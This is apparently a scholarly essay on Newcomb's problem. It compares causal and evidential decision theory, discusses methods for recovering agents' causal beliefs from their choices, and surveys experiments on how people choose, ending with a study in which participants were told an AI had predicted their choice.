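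One could object to the step in which the agent blends the probabilities under H1 and H2 into a single credence. Stern discusses a proposal by Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu on which the agent keeps the two sets of probabilities apart, so that I and O stay independent in each. He accepts that this can be reasonable for someone with no opinion about which hypothesis is true. But the agent here does have an opinion, since she gives the hypotheses even odds. Someone who gives even odds to a coin being fair or two-headed can surely be 75 per cent confident of heads, which is the average of the 50 and 100 per cent chances under the two hypotheses.

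### Stern's repair, and what is left of the view

In Stern's *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), the remedy is to average over causal hypotheses, as Lewis's version of the causal rule does, using the agent's credences in them before it supposes any act. Schwarz writes this out. With K for a causal hypothesis, the value of an option is:

EU(act) = sum over K of Cr(K) × (expected payoff given K and an intervention to perform the act)

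In the example, one-boxing is worth 900,000 dollars on H1 and 100,000 on H2, for an average of 500,000. Two-boxing is worth 1,000 dollars more on each, so it averages 501,000. The act no longer counts as evidence for H1, and the agent takes both boxes.

Schwarz points out that the interventions are now unnecessary. In the table of credences above, the hypothesis that the box is full has a probability of 0.696, and the hypothesis that it is empty has a probability of 0.304. If the box is full, an ordinary act of one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and an ordinary act of two-boxing yields $1,001,000. If it is empty, they yield nothing and $1,000. Weighted by the probabilities, the average payoffs are $696,000 for one-boxing and $697,000 for two-boxing, the same as those found earlier by supposing an intervention. The agent doesn't have to think that it is intervening, and it would make no difference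 whether its credence that it is were 0.5 or zero. The result is more or less the causal decision theory of Lewis and Brian Skyrms, with causal models as the hypotheses.

An evidential agent can use the same two hypotheses. It weighs them by Cr(K | act), which for a full box is 0.99 if it one-boxes and 0.01 if it two-boxes. The causal agent weighs them by Cr(K), which for a full box is 0.696 whichever act it chooses. Both agents can get their weights from the same table. Meek and Glymour tried to explain the difference between the agents as a difference in belief, but in Stern's repaired version of their account, the agents have the same beliefs and use different probabilities from them.

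Stern has since tried to revive the original idea. The trouble in the example arose because H1 and H2 gave the agent's own choice different chances. If both had given one-boxing a chance of 0.5, choosing it would have given the agent no evidence about which hypothesis was true, and its credence in a full box would have stayed at 0.5. Stern considers two ways to ensure that a choice gives no such evidence. The first is to count a choice as genuine only if all the options have equal chances. The second is to require that an agent making a genuine choice knows its chance of choosing each option, whatever those chances are. Under either condition, an agent that conditions on its interventions chooses as CDT recommends, but only the first also handles cases of foreknowledge.

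Stern calls the idea of equal chances commonsensical but naive, since upbringing, genes and personality all incline people one way or another. He leaves open whether to accept it. The idea is especially hard to accept in Newcomb's problem, because such inclinations are the usual explanation of how the predictor succeeds. It would require someone who has defended two-boxing for thirty years to regard their chance of one-boxing as even. The weaker requirement, that agents know their own chances, is easier to accept, but it still applies only to a person who takes their choice to be an intervention.

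### Two probability models for one story

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, also trace the dispute to different assumptions, but they use only probabilities and say that they have no need of a concept of causation. One can split the joint probability of a choice and a prediction in two ways:

P(choice, prediction) = P(choice) × P(prediction | choice)

P(choice, prediction) = P(prediction) × P(choice | prediction)

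They call the one-boxer "Fearful" and the two-boxer "Realist". Fearful uses the upper line. The player sets the probability of each choice, and the predictor sets how well the prediction matches the choice, so the best strategy is to one-box for certain. Realist uses the lower line. The predictor sets the probability of each prediction, and the player, who can't see the prediction, makes each choice with the same probability whatever the prediction was, so the best strategy is to two-box for certain.

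Wolpert and Benford prove that the two models conflict. Let a be the predictor's accuracy for both choices and z the probability that the player one-boxes. When the predictor expects one-boxing, the odds that the player does so are az to (1 − a)(1 − z). When it expects two-boxing, they are (1 − a)z to a(1 − z). Under Realist, these odds must be equal, which requires a to be 1/2 unless z is 0 or 1. In the table of credences, for instance, the odds on one-boxing are 231 to 1 if the box is full and about 1 to 42 if it is empty. Since the conflict arises at any accuracy above 1/2, Wolpert and Benford call perfect prediction a red herring. They argue that the original wording doesn't specify which model applies, and that the problem has a single correct answer once someone specifies the model.

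The proof is correct, but Realist doesn't represent a causal agent well. Neal replies that if the choice and the prediction were statistically independent, the predictor would have no skill, and its skill is the defining feature of the problem. A causal agent doesn't need to assume that independence. It can accept that its choice is a very good sign of what the predictor did and deny only that the choice affects the prediction. Neal quotes Lewis, who insists that the causal formula uses the agent's unconditional credences in the hypotheses, not its credences given the act. An agent can have both sets of credences without contradiction, as the table shows.

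Wolpert and Benford's own variation on the story shows what their models omit. They let the predictor work after the choice, perhaps by watching it, and say that nothing in their analysis changes. Fearful now worries about being seen, while Realist believes he can hide his choice well enough that the predictor has to guess. But a causal agent would switch to one box if the predictor watched the choice before filling the box. The probabilities of each combination of choice and prediction may be the same in both versions, so a model that contains only those probabilities can't represent the agent's belief about whether the choice affects the box, which is what makes the agent switch. The standard wording of the problem does specify this belief, because it rules out any influence on the box.

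### Price's proposal

Meek and Glymour treat the causal agent as an evidential agent with an unusual view of its own choices. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, instead treats the evidential agent as a causal agent with an unusual view of causes. He models this on the relation between chance and credence. Lewis held that nobody can explain what chance is without saying how it guides credence. Ned Hall later compared chance to an expert who is extremely good at judging what one piece of information implies about another.

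Price treats causation as the same sort of expert. Roughly, B depends causally on A if an expert advising someone on whether to bring about A would give B a different probability given A. Beliefs about causes are then beliefs about the probabilities that an evidential agent needs, and the two theories become "objective and subjective faces of the same practical coin". In Newcomb's problem, the expert would advise that a full box is much more likely given one-boxing. So the box's contents depend causally on the choice by Price's definition, and CDT also recommends taking one box. When two-boxers tell a successful one-boxer that she would have had another 1,000 dollars if she had taken both boxes, Price's one-boxer replies that she would have had only 1,000 dollars in total.

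The smoking gene seems to be a counterexample to the definition, because nobody can get rid of a gene by giving up cigarettes. Price agrees that they can't, but argues that deciding to smoke isn't evidence of the gene either, so smoking is the right choice under both theories. His argument depends on the tickle defence.

Price suggests separating cases like these from Newcomb's problem by asking whether people would end up richer by following EDT if chance decided which rule each of them followed. He thinks they would in Newcomb's problem but not in the gene case. But the answer in Newcomb's problem depends on when chance decides. If people acquire their rule before the examination, the predictor may detect it, and then the EDT group will find far more full boxes. If they acquire it afterwards, both groups will find equally many full boxes, and each two-boxer will leave with $1,000 more than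 if they had one-boxed.

Sjölander measures this with Δ, the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if someone makes the agent follow CDT rather than EDT. If the predictor is accurate enough for evidential agents to one-box, they do better on average than causal agents when Δ is above T/M (0.001 at the standard payoffs) and worse when it is below.

Price allows people to keep the ordinary concept of causation instead of adopting this definition. On the ordinary concept, the choice has no effect on what is in the box, so they must make an exception to CDT and take one box anyway. In Price's view, the only mistake is to keep the ordinary concept and follow CDT everywhere. Price compares people who do this to someone who insists on betting on heads because the coin is fair, even though a reliable crystal ball has shown tails.

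Most two-boxers make what Price calls a mistake. They have the ordinary concept of causation, accept the predictor's record, and take both boxes. A one-boxer can share that concept and accept that record. Price may be right that the one-boxer is more sensible, but by his own description the two have the same beliefs about the boxes and act on them in different ways. He has given two-boxers a reason to change their rule or their concept of a cause, but he has not shown that they already had the one-boxer's rule.

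### What a rule could be, apart from beliefs

If the difference isn't in belief, some other fact must make an agent causal or evidential. That fact might be the weights the agent uses. In the example, an evidential agent uses 0.99 and 0.01, while a causal agent uses 0.696 for both. For one of Schwarz's robots, this would be a fact about its program.

Hitchcock (2016) develops Meek and Glymour's proposal in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*. Stern describes Hitchcock's position, "causal decision metatheory", in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* as using causal models to state both the causal structure of a problem and the question one is asking about it. Two people can accept the same causal graph and ask different questions, one about what one-boxing would bring about and the other about what it indicates, and the graph doesn't determine which question someone will act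 on.

In Sjölander's graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's rule is also a separate cause that affects its private model of the world, the prediction and its choice. He suggests that a causal agent might think more carefully about effects than an evidential agent would, and that a predictor might detect the rule from eye movements, body language or brain activity. If so, changing an agent's rule could change the prediction even if its beliefs stayed the same.

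A defender of the belief-only view can still describe any agent that uses 0.696 for both choices as one that believes it is intervening. But an agent that really believed this would still assign probability 0.696 to finding the million after taking both boxes, because it would think the predictor couldn't have foreseen its choice. The textbook causal agent takes both boxes and assigns probability 0.01 to finding the million. Lewis appears to have been a two-boxer of the textbook kind. In a passage that Price quotes, he grants that one-boxers are "richly pre-rewarded" and that two-boxers like himself are not, and says that this proves nothing about who is rational.

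If all two-boxers expected to find the million as often as the belief-only view implies, their beliefs would explain their choices, and there would be no further fact about which rule they followed. Lewis's remark suggests that some two-boxers expect the box to be empty and take both anyway. A one-boxer could agree with Lewis about the chance of a full box after either choice, and agree that the choice has no influence on it. They would still follow different rules, since the one-boxer would act on the probability of the million given the choice, and Lewis on its probability whatever the choice.

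## Recovering causal beliefs from choices

An observer might hope to learn from a one-boxer's other choices, without asking, whether they believe they can influence the prediction. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences among options with uncertain outcomes are consistent enough, those preferences determine both the person's probabilities and how much the person values each outcome. Economists and computer scientists have since tried to derive people's beliefs about causes from their preferences in the same way.

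Changing the prizes in Newcomb's problem reveals only the probability gap, which isn't enough to recover the agent's causal beliefs. The newer results use choices in which the agent can act on other variables or sees different data each time.

### Ranking interventions

Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, consider an agent that ranks interventions. An intervention may set several variables at once, and some are conditional, such as "if the interest rate is 5 per cent, borrow $1,000,000". In their framework, a causal model is a set of equations that determine each variable's value from the other variables and from outside factors that nobody can set.

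Their main idea is to infer what effect an agent expects an action to have from the agent's indifference between two options. Suppose a central bank compares raising interest rates with raising them and also directly setting unemployment at 6 per cent. If the bank is indifferent between the two, this suggests it expects higher rates alone to bring unemployment to 6 per cent.

The agent's preferences must satisfy five axioms:

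- **Cancellation.** Suppose two lists of actions contain the same interventions, equally often, in every possible circumstance. The agent can't rank every action on the first list at least as high as its partner on the second, and one of them higher.
- **Model Uniqueness.** Once the outside factors are fixed, the agent takes only one combination of values for the other variables seriously.
- **Definiteness.** After any intervention, every other variable has some value that the agent treats as the result.
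- **Centeredness.** Setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else.
- **Recursivity.** Effects never run in a circle.

Halpern and Piermont prove that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there are a causal model, probabilities for the outside factors and utilities for the outcomes under which the agent prefers whichever intervention has the higher expected utility.

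### Which way the arrow points

Newcomb's problem illustrates this with two variables, the agent's choice and the contents of the opaque box. Suppose the agent, left alone, would two-box and find the opaque box empty. Someone offers to make the agent one-box, to fill the opaque box, or to do both. The table gives the payoff the agent expects, in dollars.

| What the agent believes | Make it one-box | Fill the box | Do both |
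|---|---|---|---|
| The choice affects the contents | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The contents affect the choice | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Neither affects the other | 0 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |

An agent that is indifferent between the first and third offers thinks one-boxing by itself fills the box, so the arrow in its causal graph runs from the choice to the contents. If it is indifferent between the second and third offers, the arrow runs from the contents to the choice. If it is indifferent in neither case, its graph has no arrow between the choice and the contents.

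The test works because the four possible outcomes pay four different sums. If the transparent box were empty, the last two columns would be equal in every row, and an observer couldn't tell whether the agent thought the contents affected its choice. Halpern and Piermont prove that the causal model is unique exactly when the preferences satisfy a stronger form of Definiteness, under which the indifference test always picks out a single value.

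That uniqueness covers the causal model but not the probabilities. The theorem can still apply to an agent that is unsure about influence if one of the outside factors determines whether the influence is real. Suppose one agent gives influence a probability of 0.5 and values money equally either way. Another gives it a probability of 0.1 but cares nine times as much about money if the influence is real as it does otherwise. The two agents rank every intervention identically. To recover an agent's credence in influence, an observer has to assume that a dollar is worth the same to the agent whether or not the influence is real. That assumption is reasonable, but the agent's choices don't establish it.

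### Learning a graph from how someone reads data

Few people can set the contents of the box. In *Subjective Causality in Choice* (Ellis and Thysen, 2022), the agent controls only its own action, and the data it sees varies. The agent uses a fixed causal graph to predict from the data what each action would bring about, and it most often chooses the action with the best predicted outcome. The observer sees how often the agent chooses each action for each dataset.

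The main example is a doctor choosing between two treatments for Alzheimer's disease. The records cover plaques and tangles, two kinds of protein deposit in the brain. Patients on treatment A almost never have plaques, while those on treatment B almost always do. Tangles are also less common with treatment A, occurring in 25 per cent of patients compared with 75 per cent with treatment B.

| Plaques | Tangles | Share of patients who are healthy |
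|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.6 |
| Yes | No | 0.7 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.3 |

A doctor who thinks the treatment affects tangles expects treatment A to leave 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 50 per cent of patients healthy and treatment B 40 per cent, so she prescribes A. Another doctor thinks tangles influenced which treatment past patients received, which makes tangles a confounder, a common cause of treatment and health. She therefore uses the overall rate of tangles, 50 per cent, for both treatments. She expects 40 per cent of patients to be healthy on A and 50 per cent on B, so she prescribes B. The doctors have the same records and want the same thing, so their choices reveal the difference in their causal graphs.

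An observer can also construct data to test a particular part of the doctor's graph. If plaques are unrelated to everything else in these records and the doctor becomes indifferent between treatments, every route from treatment to health in her graph must pass through plaques. Ellis and Thysen show that a finite number of such datasets is enough.

Their result assumes that the agent cares about one outcome, believes its action can affect that outcome, and never revises its graph. It also assumes that the data contain every combination of values, and that if two variables both directly cause a third, the graph has an arrow between those two.

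Even then, choices can't distinguish between some graphs. Two graphs lead to the same choices when they have the same outcome, the same confounders, and the same shortest routes to the outcome from the action and from each confounder. For example, one doctor may think the treatment affects plaques and plaques affect health. Another may agree but think plaques do some of their damage by causing tangles. Both doctors make the same predictions from any data, so no choice of treatment could tell them apart.

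### The false arrow

These methods all assume that the agent chooses by predicting what its acts would cause, and then solve for its causal beliefs. An evidential agent doesn't choose that way, so an observer who uses these methods may attribute beliefs to it that it doesn't have.

Suppose the records cover 1,000 players of Newcomb's problem, half of whom one-boxed, and the predictor was right 99 per cent of the time with both groups. The host occasionally pays the wrong sum, so every combination of choice, prediction and payout occurs, but these errors are rare enough to ignore in the figures. In the textbook causal agent's graph, the choice and the prediction both affect the payout, with no arrow between them. Ellis and Thysen's last assumption excludes this graph, so an observer using their method has to add an arrow between the choice and the prediction, in either direction.

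| Arrow the observer adds | Expected dollars, one-boxing | Expected dollars, two-boxing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prediction to the choice | 500,000 | 501,000 | Both boxes |
| From the choice to the prediction | 990,000 | 11,000 | One box |

The first arrow makes the prediction a confounder, as in the second doctor's graph. The agent then uses the overall share of full boxes, 0.5, for both options. The agent's choice therefore matches the textbook causal agent's, although that agent doesn't think the prediction controls what it does. With the second arrow, the agent uses the share of full boxes among people who chose as it does. An evidential agent that takes its probabilities from the records does the same calculation whatever the records contain, so more data can't reveal the mistake.

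So the observer would conclude that the evidential agent believes its choice causes the whole 979,000-dollar difference in winnings. The method wouldn't show how the agent supposedly thinks this happens, because there is already a direct arrow from the choice to the payout, and adding a longer route through the prediction doesn't change what the agent does.

The result of Halpern and Piermont's method depends on how an evidential agent understands the offers. If it treats "make it one-box" as its own ordinary act, it ranks one-boxing above two-boxing. In any of their models without an arrow from the choice to the contents, two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the outside factors are. So if utility is simply money, the observer has to add the arrow to explain that ranking.

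Conditional offers might expose the mistake. An evidential agent prefers one box when it doesn't know what the opaque box contains, but it may prefer both once it learns the contents, whether the box is full or empty. If it ranks conditional interventions the same way, it violates Cancellation, and the observer finds that no causal model fits.

The agent might also take "make it one-box" literally and imagine a stranger tossing a coin and moving the agent's hand. One-boxing because of a coin toss is normally no evidence about an earlier prediction, so an evidential agent would now rank two-boxing higher. The observer would correctly infer that the agent believes its choice has no influence on the prediction, but only by using offers to which an evidential agent and a causal agent would respond the same way if they had the same beliefs.

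An observer who instead assumed that everyone follows evidential decision theory would make the opposite mistake, and conclude that a textbook two-boxer doubts the predictor's accuracy or already knows what it predicted.

None of these theorems recovers an agent's rule and its beliefs together. *Magical thinking* (Daley and Sadowski, 2017) comes nearest. It studies games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the paper's model, players act as if their expectations about an opponent vary with their own choice, and their behaviour fixes the model's parameters almost uniquely. However, as with the probability gap, measuring how much the expectations vary doesn't show whether a player treats its choice as evidence of what the opponent will do or as an influence on it.

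### From theorems to experiments

Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen conclude in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) that researchers can't yet apply this theory to real choices. Halpern and Piermont's method would require people to make impractically many choices, as would a related method by Pablo Schenone, in which people rank pairs made up of an intervention and a bet on what follows. Ellis and Thysen's method needs far fewer choices but assumes that people make no mistakes when fitting a graph to data. All three methods also assume that people maximize expected utility, though people generally don't.

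The review describes a 2025 study in which Sandro Ambuehl and Jindi Huang asked people about their beliefs instead. Participants interacted with a system of three two-valued variables for 100 rounds, then stated how likely each variable was to take each value if someone set one or more of the others. Ambuehl and Huang checked whether a single graph fitted to the data, or a weighted average of several, could have produced all the answers. The answers were about three times closer to the best-fitting average than random answers would be, though the average left much of the variation unexplained.

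The participants' answers also predicted their choices well. The graphs they drew of the same system predicted neither their choices nor their other answers. So if someone is asked to draw an arrow between the choice and the prediction, the drawing may not show what they believe.

*Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions* (Ambuehl and Huang, 2026) registers a larger experiment with a planned sample of 1,080 people. In one task, as in Newcomb's problem, the participants' action can be correlated with an outcome that it doesn't affect. Participants see a signal of the outcome, choose an action, and then see the outcome. Those who act more often after a good signal will find that good outcomes tend to follow their action.

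The task can show whether people mistake this correlation for an effect, but it wouldn't distinguish evidential from causal agents. As in the tickle defence, anyone who has seen the signal and understands the system learns nothing more from their own action, so both kinds of agent should ignore the correlation. The study's plan, *Analysis Plan for "Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions"*, notes that different weighted averages of graphs can imply the same beliefs, so even a perfect fit wouldn't generally reveal how much credence a person gives to each graph.

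### False causal beliefs that survive experience

A regular player might go on believing in an influence that doesn't exist. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) show in *Unintended Consequences* that false causal beliefs can last forever. In one of their examples, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn because its members believe the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as they expect, so they have no reason to skip the ritual once, which would expose their mistake. By contrast, a governor who pays for dead cobras to reduce the number of snakes soon learns that he was wrong, because people start breeding cobras and the number goes up.

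Halpern and colleagues call the tribe's situation a steady state, in which the agent takes the best action given its beliefs and the results give it no reason to change those beliefs. If chance plays no part and the agent could in principle come to accept the true model, its behaviour always settles into a steady state, but its beliefs may still be false.

A causal agent that wrongly believes its choice fixes the prediction is even less likely to discover its mistake than the tribe. Against a predictor with a reliability of 0.99, it finds the million 99 times in 100 when it one-boxes, and if it ever tries two-boxing, it finds the opaque box empty 99 times in 100, as it expected. Letting a coin decide would expose the error, provided the predictor couldn't foresee how the coin would land. Years of consistent one-boxing are therefore no evidence that a player has stopped believing that its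 choice influences the prediction and must be following EDT.

When chance does play a part, behaviour may never settle. In another example from the same paper, an agent is sure that one of two actions succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but doesn't know which is which. Both actually succeed half the time. Whichever action the agent repeats, it eventually decides that action is the worse one and switches to the other, so it keeps switching forever even though its rule never changes. A player who alternates between one-boxing and two-boxing might likewise be revising their beliefs rather than their rule.

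### Extracting a model from a capable agent

Other theorems start from how well an agent performs. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it chooses well after many different changes to that environment. An observer who knows what the agent does after each change can reconstruct the model.

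The proof works by finding the point at which the best decision switches. As an invented example, suppose an agent wins the same prize for correctly guessing rain as for correctly guessing dry weather. An experimenter can make it rain with probability m and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The agent knows m and switches its guess from dry to rain when m reaches 0.375. At that point the total chance of rain must be 1/2, so the natural chance p satisfies:

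0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5

This gives p = 0.2. With more variables, similar switching points also reveal which ones cause which.

The observer needs to know the agent's utility function to do this calculation, and Richens and Everitt assume that it is known and fixed. If the agent valued a correct guess of rain three times as much, it would switch when m was only 0.0625. An observer who thought the prizes were equal would then estimate the natural chance of rain at about 0.47.

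They also assume that the decision doesn't influence anything else that affects the payoff. In Newcomb's problem, this assumption rules out the belief that an observer wants to discover. Their standard of good performance is also causal, since they measure a decision by its expected utility as an intervention. By that standard, an evidential agent that one-boxes makes a $1,000 mistake. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to decisions that do influence the environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it this way in 2025 for sequences of decisions.

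Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The observer gives the agent instructions, such as reaching one state and then another, and sees what it does. Many of the instructions offer two incompatible ways to succeed, and the one that the agent pursues shows which is likelier to work. The agent's probability of success must always be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for goals with up to n steps. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the observer can estimate it with an error of at most:

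√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an agent that always does as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps, the error in estimating a probability of 0.5 is at most about 0.07. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the estimates were still accurate on average when the agent failed completely at some goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of an agent that can pursue only immediate results puts no limits on what these probabilities could be.

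These assumptions are weaker than Savage's because the agent has to be competent but not consistent in all its preferences. They are also stronger in that the observer must know which goal the agent is pursuing at each moment. The agent must also see the whole state of its environment, which a player in Newcomb's problem can't do because one box is closed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of that state.

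The observer recovers the true environment as encoded in the agent's behaviour, not necessarily what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues also give a version for beliefs, which assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model. That model contains the probability of each next state given the current state and the action. It doesn't generally show the direction of causation between two variables that change at the same time. It also wouldn't distinguish an evidential agent that trusts the predictor from a causal agent that is certain its choice fixes the box's contents, since the two can assign the same probabilities.

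## What experiments on people show about belief and choice

Most researchers who have given Newcomb's problem to ordinary people recorded only which boxes the participants took. One recent team also asked how accurate participants thought the predictor was, but nobody seems to have measured how strongly participants believe that their choice affects the prediction.

### Early counts

Before 1969, Nozick put the problem to friends and students, who divided almost evenly, according to Slate. After Gardner's column, 652 readers sent in a choice, and 483 of them (74 per cent) would take one box. These readers were not a random sample, since they had just read an argument for each side and had cared enough to write in. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects the older figures and presents two newer experiments.

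MacCrimmon and Larson ran the first controlled study in 1979, and 17 of their 19 participants took one box. Some of the 17 may have believed that their choice could affect the earlier prediction, and someone following causal decision theory with that belief would also have taken one box.

Philosophers lean the other way. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 31 per cent favoured one-boxing and 40 per cent two-boxing. Philosophers are more likely than magazine readers to know that in the story the choice cannot affect the prediction, and more likely to have studied the case for CDT, so the difference between the groups could come from their beliefs or their rules for choosing.

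### Shafir and Tversky's imaginary program

Shafir and Tversky gave the problem to their 40 participants at the end of a session on prisoner's dilemmas. According to their instructions, which Neal quotes, one box held 20 points and the other held 250 or nothing. The program from MIT had supposedly guessed so well that 92 per cent of people who took only the second box found 250 points in it, compared with 17 per cent of people who took both. Participants told the experimenter their choice before pressing a key, so that the program couldn't change its guess. Of the 40, 26 people (65 per cent) took only the second box and 14 took both.

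With these payoffs, an evidential agent takes one box if the probability gap is above 20/250, or 0.08. A predictor equally good with both choices would need a reliability of only 0.54. The stated gap was 0.92 − 0.17 = 0.75, so an evidential agent that believed the instructions expected 230 points from one box and 62.5 from two. An evidential agent would have taken both boxes only if it was more than 89 per cent sure that the contents were unrelated to its choice. The 14 two-boxers are therefore unlikely to have been evidential agents with ordinary doubts about the instructions.

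The 26 one-boxers are harder to interpret. To take one box, a causal agent would have needed a credence of about 11 per cent in an influence as strong as the stated gap. That is a hundred times the credence it needs at the standard payoffs, but it is not absurd for someone hearing about a remarkable machine.

Neal doubts that the experiment posed a real Newcomb problem. The points were worth about a dollar, and participants had little time to think, having answered dozens of other questions in about 40 minutes. Arif Ahmed has suggested that participants thought the program detected their initial inclinations. By the tickle defence, an evidential agent that believed this and knew its own inclinations would take both boxes, so EDT wouldn't explain why some participants took only one. Neal sees little reason to think participants believed this about the program.

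### Acting as if

Shafir and Tversky thought one-boxing had no justification without backward causation. They explained it as quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as though they held a magical belief they wouldn't endorse if asked. This explanation depends on the causal rule being right. Someone who follows the evidential rule takes one box while denying that the choice affects what's in it, so they fit the description too.

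Their other results don't remove the difficulty. *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) connects Newcomb's problem with "nonconsequential" reasoning, in which people fail to think through what they would do in each possible case. In its prisoner's dilemmas, some people cooperated when they didn't know the other player's move, though they would have defected had they known it, whichever move it was. But an evidential agent that expects the other player to resemble it does the same. While it doesn't know the other player's move, its own cooperation is evidence that the other player cooperated. Once it knows the move, its own choice provides no further evidence about it, so the agent defects.

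In a paper on magical thinking, Arad reports an experiment by George Quattrone and Tversky in which participants in a supposed medical test chose actions that led to a favourable diagnosis, such as a strong heart, even though the actions couldn't affect their health. The actions did bring about the diagnosis, so a causal agent who simply wanted to hear something pleasant about their heart would have made the same choices, even though those choices look like evidential reasoning.

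Asking people whether they believe their choice influences the prediction may also fail to show why they chose as they did. The psychologist Jane Risen argues that people can recognize a belief as irrational and still let it guide them, which she calls acquiescence. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, gives the example of students who avoid stepping on a seal in a campus building, though they know that stepping on it won't stop them graduating. Similarly, a one-boxer might sincerely deny that their choice can influence the prediction, yet choose as if it could.

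### From 85 per cent to 34 per cent

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports by far the largest swing. In both of its experiments, participants imagined being on a game show whose host offers them $1,000. Before the show, a machine that had never been wrong in two million predictions predicted whether they would take the money. If it predicted that they would refuse, $1,000,000 went into their bank account. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing, and accepting it corresponds to two-boxing.

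In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people (84.8 per cent) one-boxed. The second version of the story added a sentence about how the machine collects information about contestants before they arrive and uses it to predict what they will do. Only 31 of the 92 people given this version (33.7 per cent) one-boxed.

The researchers think most one-boxers tacitly assume that their choice affects the money. On their account, people act on a rule of thumb that two very strongly correlated things must be causally connected, without forming the belief explicitly. The second experiment weakened that assumption, and a majority then chose as CDT recommends. If the researchers are right, most people in both experiments were causal agents and differed only in what they took the causes to be.

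The two experiments also differed in their comprehension questions, though. The first asked two, both about cases where the machine is right, while the second asked four, to include cases where it is wrong. The researchers suspect that these questions mattered more than the added sentence, because Shafir and Tversky had also described how their program worked and still found that most participants chose one box.

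But the extra questions may have changed people's reasoning without changing their beliefs about causes. To answer them, participants had to work out that someone who accepts the $1,000 after the machine predicted a refusal ends up with $1,001,000, and that someone who refuses after it predicted acceptance gets nothing. Working this out takes them through most of the payoff table, which is how the argument for two-boxing is usually taught. A person torn between the two rules could come to favour the causal one without changing their view of the machine.

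The researchers also recruited the first group through Amazon Mechanical Turk and the second through Prolific. In each experiment, they excluded about 71 per cent of participants for failing attention checks or comprehension questions, including questions about an unrelated story. Depending on how the excluded people would have chosen, the share of one-boxers among everyone recruited could be between 24 and 96 per cent in the first experiment and between 10 and 81 per cent in the second. These ranges overlap so much that the two full groups might not have differed. A harder test could also have selected people who read payoff tables well, and such people may favour two boxes anyway.

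Neither experiment measured what participants believed about causes. With a million dollars at stake and a machine that never fails, a causal agent takes the extra $1,000 only if its credence that its choice influences the prediction is below 1 in 1,000. For the researchers' explanation to hold, one sentence and two questions must have pushed about half of the participants below that level. Participants could drop an all-or-nothing rule of thumb that abruptly, but a gradual change in credence probably wouldn't be enough.

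The machine's record also gives people a reason to doubt the added sentence. Someone who accepts that all two million predictions were correct should be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1.5 in a million. As McKay thought, a record that good could make people suspect an influence. The philosopher Dilip Ninan argues that anyone facing the problem should give such an influence at least a small credence, and that CDT then recommends taking only one box. If he is right, we need to explain why so many people in the second experiment accepted the $1,000.

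### What two-boxers wanted to hear

In a follow-up question, the researchers asked participants to imagine waking up after a hard night, unable to remember what they had chosen, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. An agent that strictly follows causal decision theory accepts the $1,000 but would rather learn that it had refused it, because having refused would mean it was almost certainly a millionaire.

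| Experiment and choice | Preferred to learn they had one-boxed | Preferred to learn they had two-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| First, one-boxers | 76 | 8 |
| First, two-boxers | 6 | 9 |
| Second, one-boxers | 30 | 1 |
| Second, two-boxers | 5 | 56 |

Only 11 of the 76 two-boxers answered like textbook causal agents. The researchers conclude that two-boxers without philosophical training mostly don't distinguish what they would choose from what they would like to find out.

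Another possibility is that they didn't believe the machine could predict their choice. Someone who thinks it is guessing has no reason to take refusing the $1,000 as evidence of a million dollars, and would rather learn that they took the $1,000. This is true of both evidential and causal agents, so 65 of the 76 two-boxers gave the answers that evidential agents who doubted the machine would give. The online post *Operationalizing Newcomb's Problem* describes its writer's first reaction to the problem, which was to want both boxes because "I just don't believe in this 'perfect predictor'".

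However, participants may have wanted to hear that they had stuck to what they had just said. The researchers didn't ask them how accurate they thought the machine was, which would have helped to distinguish doubt about the machine from a wish to be consistent.

The researchers tested whether two-boxers care less about the past in general, using a story about a pill whose effects might be in the participant's past or future. Two-boxers were no more likely than one-boxers to prefer having bad experiences in the past and good ones in the future. In the second experiment, 38 per cent of two-boxers and 42 per cent of one-boxers had this preference.

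### An AI that predicted nothing

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 people, which measured part of what earlier researchers had left out. In the main task, participants played for real money, with a dollar in one box and either three dollars or nothing in the other. The researchers told some participants that an AI had predicted their choice, and others that a random device had determined the contents. They told everyone that the contents were already fixed and that nothing they did could change them. In fact, the AI made no predictions.

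In the first experiment, 41 of 100 people one-boxed with the AI and 26 of 100 with a random wheel. The second experiment had 601 participants. Some of them first chatted with an AI that asked about their attitudes to risk and luck, or watched trial draws from the random generator. After choosing, but before seeing what they had won, participants imagined playing 100 times, starting fresh each time, and estimated how often the prediction would match the choice they had made.

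| Source of the prediction | One-boxed | Average estimate of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random generator | 15.3% | 50.4% |
| Random generator, after trial draws | 15.3% | 49.7% |
| AI | 45.0% | 62.1% |
| AI, after a chat | 42.0% | 62.9% |

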